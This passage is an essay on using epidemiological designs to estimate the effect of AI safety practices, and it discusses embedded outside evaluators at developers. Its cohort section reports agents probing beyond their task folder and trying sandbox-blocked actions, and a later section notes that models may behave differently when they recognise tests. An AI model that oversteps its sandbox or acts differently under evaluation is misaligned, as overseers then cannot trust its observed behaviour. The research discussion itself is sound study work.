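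The design does not control for factors that change from day to day. Redelmeier and Tibshirani note that a driver under emotional stress may both phone more and drive worse. Their timing data make stress less likely to be the full explanation. The risk was 4.8 times as high for calls within five minutes of the crash but only 1.3 times as high for calls more than 15 minutes before it, and stress would often last longer than that.

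The correction for driving time was more controversial. Young's *Driving Consistency Errors Overestimate Crash Risk from Cellular Conversation* used GPS data from 240 vehicles in Chicago. On average, a vehicle had been on the road at the same time the day before for only 14.8% of the minutes it spent driving. Multiplying 6.5 by 0.148 gives 0.96, so the whole effect disappears.

Both corrections assume that people phone only while driving. Suppose that someone drives for a share d of the control period and phones n times as often when not driving as when driving. The correct multiplier is then

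d + (1 − d)n

This equals d only if n is zero. If people phoned half as often when they were not driving, Young's 14.8% would give a multiplier of 0.57 and a risk ratio of 3.7. Young accepts that his data came from drivers in another city and do not prove the early estimate was entirely an error.

*Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) later avoided this problem by using footage from cameras in cars. It compared the six seconds before each of 566 crashes with up to four other six-second segments in which the same person was driving under similar conditions. The odds ratio was 1.16 (interval 0.50–2.70) for talking on a hand-held phone and 2.22 (1.07–4.63) for texting. The earlier estimate of 4.3 for calls was therefore probably too high, although the studies are not fully comparable because many of the crashes filmed were minor.

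Owens and colleagues also describe two analyses that Klauer and others ran on the same driving data. For moderately complex distractions, an ordinary case-control analysis gave an odds ratio of 2.1, while comparing drivers with themselves in similar conditions gave 1.3. Differences between drivers and situations seem to explain much of the association in the first analysis.

McEvoy and others also found a fourfold risk among drivers in Western Australia. In *Role of mobile phones in motor vehicle crashes resulting in hospital attendance*, they recommend the design for brief behaviours that raise the risk of a rare event for a short time. A few AI settings fit this description. Customers may switch human approval of an agent's actions on and off, and some tools are only available part of the time. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that gives generic advice when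 usage limits stop it from looking up a customer's order history.

Suppose investigators compare each incident with the same deployment at the same hour a week earlier. If approval was off only at the time of the incident in 60 deployments, and only a week earlier in 20, switching it off is associated with three times the odds of an incident. The customer's industry, the developer's culture and the usual users cannot explain this. Investigators could also check the logs to see whether the agent was running in the earlier hour, which would avoid a dispute like the one over driving time. However, customers in a hurry may both switch approval off and give the agent worse instructions, which would distort the result as stress could in the phone study.

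The design fails for changes that go only one way. If a developer moves its customers from version 1 of a model to version 2 and never back, some deployments will have had version 1 a week before the incident and version 2 at the time, but none will have had the reverse. The odds ratio for version 2 is therefore infinite, even if version 2 is safer. The study of crashes in bright sunlight used control days both before and after each crash to avoid bias from trends, which works because a crash cannot change the weather. An AI incident can easily lead a company to change its settings, so the days after it are not suitable controls.

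Case-crossover studies also cannot estimate the effect of outside testing before release, because that testing never varies within one version. They also cannot estimate the effect of anything that causes harm over months.

### Comparing developers before and after a change

If developers adopt a practice at different times, investigators can compare the change in incidents at one that has just adopted it with the change at others that have not done so yet. In this invented example, developer A starts monitoring its systems in July:

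| Incidents per million conversations | January to June | July to December | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Developers not yet monitoring | 8 | 6.4 | 0.80 |

Dividing 0.60 by 0.80 gives 0.75, so monitoring is associated with 25% fewer incidents. Developer A's higher starting count cancels out, as do trends that affect every developer equally, such as growing press attention. The estimate is wrong if developer A's incidents would have fallen faster than the others' even without monitoring, for example because it started monitoring after an unusually bad half-year, as with the turn lanes built after crashes.

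New models are a bigger problem. If developer A also released a better model in July, the 25% combines the effects of the model and the monitoring. The model's effect could be much larger, since chatbots' responses to people in crisis seem to have improved quickly during 2025. Investigators could reduce this problem by looking only at customers who kept the old model after monitoring began. Those customers may be unusual, but they would be compared with themselves before July. Monitoring may also reveal more incidents, which would hide some of its benefit.

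Developers that adopted the practice earlier are poor comparisons if its effect builds up slowly. Suppose that monitoring cuts developer A's rate from 10 to 8 in its first year. Over the same year, the rate at developer B, which started a year earlier, falls from 8 to 6 as its staff get better at using the system. The difference between the two changes is

(8 − 10) − (6 − 8) = 0

Monitoring helped both companies but appears useless. Comparing only with developers that have not yet adopted it avoids this error, until none are left.

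With so few developers, chance is hard to rule out. If one of nine developers adopts a practice that does nothing, that developer still has a one in nine chance of showing the largest fall in incidents. Comparing a developer's business customers would give more precise results, because they are far more numerous and often upgrade on different dates. However, careful customers may upgrade first, which could bias the comparison.

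Legal deadlines can help investigators estimate a practice's effect, because a company that adopts the practice on the date a law requires it is not reacting to its own recent incidents. For example, the EU's rules for high-risk systems will apply to uses such as hiring eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products. During those months, investigators could compare the change in hiring incidents with the change in product incidents.

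That comparison would have serious weaknesses. The duty to report incidents starts on the same dates as the other rules, so recorded incidents could rise while actual harm falls. Incidents discovered by outsiders would therefore be a better outcome measure than official reports. Companies may also rush systems onto the market before the deadline, since most systems already on the market by then will be exempt. Developers just below the computing threshold in California's law could serve as a comparison for those above it, but there may be very few of them, and a law has little effect on companies that already do what it requires.

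### Following a group of agents

In a cohort study, investigators know the whole group from the start, so they do not have to find controls or rely on press reports for cases. Jiang and Colditz enrolled 200 AI agents built on nine models from five developers. Every agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in an isolated computer environment that logged each command.

The researchers told the agents which files each task needed, but did not forbid them to open the other files in the task folder. They called it "curiosity" when an agent opened one of these other files, and "probing" when it went beyond the folder, for example by searching the system or trying something that the environment blocked. Curiosity occurred in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probing in 18%. Agents that had shown curiosity earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of probing later (interval 1.08 to 3.55). This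 estimate adjusts for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was.

In a second cohort, 106 agents on the same nine models each did 20 tasks. The behaviour of interest was checking the data before deciding how to analyse them. Agents gave a wrong answer or none in 30% of tasks. Those that had checked more often in earlier tasks were less likely to do so on the next one, with an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.67–0.98) for each standard deviation of extra checking.

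Giving all the agents the same tasks means they don't have to be matched on use. Adjusting for the model also removes constant differences between developers. Agents with the same model still varied enough to compare. In the second cohort, when two of them did the same task, one was right and the other wrong 19% of the time.

But the agents chose their own behaviour, and Jiang and Colditz state that unmeasured confounding "cannot be ruled out". Being stuck on an error might lead an agent both to open spare files and to probe the system. Forbidding it to open the files would then not prevent the probing. A fairly weak hidden factor would be enough to make the result inconclusive, since the lower limit of 1.08 has an E-value of only about 1.4. Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity could avoid a quarter of probing (interval 5% to 38%), but only if the association is causal.

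One argument against assigning an agent's behaviour at random is that an agent told to be curious shows obedience rather than curiosity. This is a good reason to study how agents behave on their own, but it matters less for developer practices. For example, researchers could randomly assign whether a developer restricts which files an agent can open.

Neither cohort measured serious incidents. To study those, researchers would have to follow a very large number of deployed systems. These systems would do different work for different users, which would bring back the confounding that identical tasks removed.

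### Assigning safeguards at random

Suppose a developer gives a new safeguard for conversations about suicide to a random half of its users. The two halves will have about the same number of vulnerable teenagers and the same mix of conversation topics, even if no one measures either. Any difference in harm larger than chance would produce must come from the safeguard or from how the incidents were recorded.

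Searches up to December 2026 found no published trial that randomly assigned a safeguard to real users and counted serious incidents. One difficulty is size. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly this many incidents:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (log of the odds ratio)²

Detecting an odds ratio of 0.54 requires about 83 incidents, and detecting one of 0.8 requires about 630. If one account in 10,000 has an incident each year without the safeguard, a year-long trial would need 1.1 million accounts to detect the larger effect and 7 million to detect the smaller one. The largest chatbots have more than enough users for this, but few business products do. A trial that counted something more common, such as poor responses to people in crisis, would need far fewer users, but it would not show directly how much serious harm the safeguard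 prevents.

Attackers can bias a trial by moving between the groups. Suppose each half of the accounts would have had 100 incidents, and a filter on one half prevents none of them but leads attackers to move 30 of them to the other half. The groups then have 70 and 130 incidents, which gives an odds ratio of 0.54, although the total is still 200. Assigning the filter to whole countries would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare.

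Random assignment also does not prevent reporting bias, which could make a monitoring system look harmful. The investigators would need a way to find incidents that works equally well in both groups, such as reviewing the same percentage of conversations from each, chosen at random.

It would be wrong to withhold a safeguard that clearly works. Redelmeier and Tibshirani ruled out assigning drivers to use phones because that would have been very difficult and possibly unethical. But developers often release changes gradually, so they could choose by lottery which users get a safeguard first. The other users would get it some weeks later and serve as controls until then.

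A lottery among users cannot test practices that cover a whole company. A developer cannot apply a whistleblower policy to half its staff or a safety framework to half its decisions, and nobody can assign it a safety culture. Outside testing of flagship models is also hard to randomise, because there are few such models and developers would not accept random assignment. A regulator could partly get round this by randomly choosing which of the many organisations that deploy AI to inspect first. This would show the effect of inspections, and possibly of the monitoring that organisations introduce in response.

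### Experiments on teams of agents

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work together, and researchers can organise such teams however they like. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

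A team had one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With the three models that showed the largest gaps, teams scored 35 to 59 percentage points below a single agent doing the whole job. The researchers then tried several changes, and estimated these average gains over the basic team:

| Change | Gain in safety score |
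|---|---|
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15 points |
| Both | 32 points |
| Group chat | 13 points (compatible with chance) |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. Having a lead worked well with three models but unevenly with Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable option. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

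The researchers decided which teams had a safety lead, so more careful teams could not choose one for themselves. The 26-point gain is therefore much better causal evidence than an association between companies. The explanation for the gain is less certain. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of the gain, but the researchers did not assign them, so this part of the study is observational. The link was also much weaker in a second task.

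Safety conflicted with keeping costs low, so a higher safety score also meant higher costs. The lead may have made teams more cautious without making their programs any better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

The results varied so much between tasks that applying them directly to real workplaces would be unwise. Teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task, at 59 points, but the smallest gap, at 3 points, on the second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. All the models came from one developer, and the study measured test scores rather than harm to patients.

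Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the limits of testing only finished models. One remedy is to make tests more like real use. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave after launch. OpenAI reports that this improved its risk estimates and made models less likely to recognise the tests.

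Researchers could also test a safeguard by replaying conversations with and without it, so that the user and the subject were identical in both runs. But a replay cannot show how the user would have reacted to a different answer, and in a crisis that reaction largely determines whether anyone is harmed. The best check would be to test a few safeguards both in simulation and in a randomised release, and see how well the simulations predicted the release results.

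### Who could run these studies?

Developers could run most of these studies on their own, but they have an interest in the results. In the Toronto phone study, the phone companies supplied 100 days of records for each driver without being told which day the crash happened, and they took no part in the analysis. AI investigators could ask for a deployment's settings in the same way, although a developer would often already know about the incident.

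Two leading developers now give outside evaluators some internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

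Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, so readers know it is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

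OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Access is narrower than at Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, and OpenAI decides whether they may see more. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI declined, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's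 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people for four months and a similar right to explain the limits of the work.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. These terms are still better than those in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's (2026) post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

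None of these organisations has announced a study of incidents among customers. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Apollo Research is looking for attempts by models to undermine their own training or oversight. A case-crossover study would instead need access to customers' settings and activity logs. Six weeks could be enough to analyse existing logs, but not to wait for rare incidents or run a year-long trial.

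Redaction could be a problem even for a single odds ratio. Anyone who has the odds ratio and confidence interval from a simple matched-pair study can calculate the approximate number of discordant pairs. In the invented study of 200 pairs, the odds ratio of 0.54 and interval of 0.36–0.81 imply roughly 35 discordant pairs of one kind and 65 of the other. A company that wants to keep its number of incidents secret might therefore object to publishing the interval, and without it nobody could judge the result.

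Companies might allow favourable results to appear in full and redact the others. Investigators could guard against this if, before seeing any data, they publish the study plan and agree with the companies that the estimate and its interval will appear whatever the result.

A comparison between developers would also need one organisation with access to several of them. As a precedent, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report assessed the risks of AI agents used inside the companies. To study harm to customers, the same four companies would have to let an outsider sample the same fraction of each company's usage logs and apply one definition of a serious incident to all of them.
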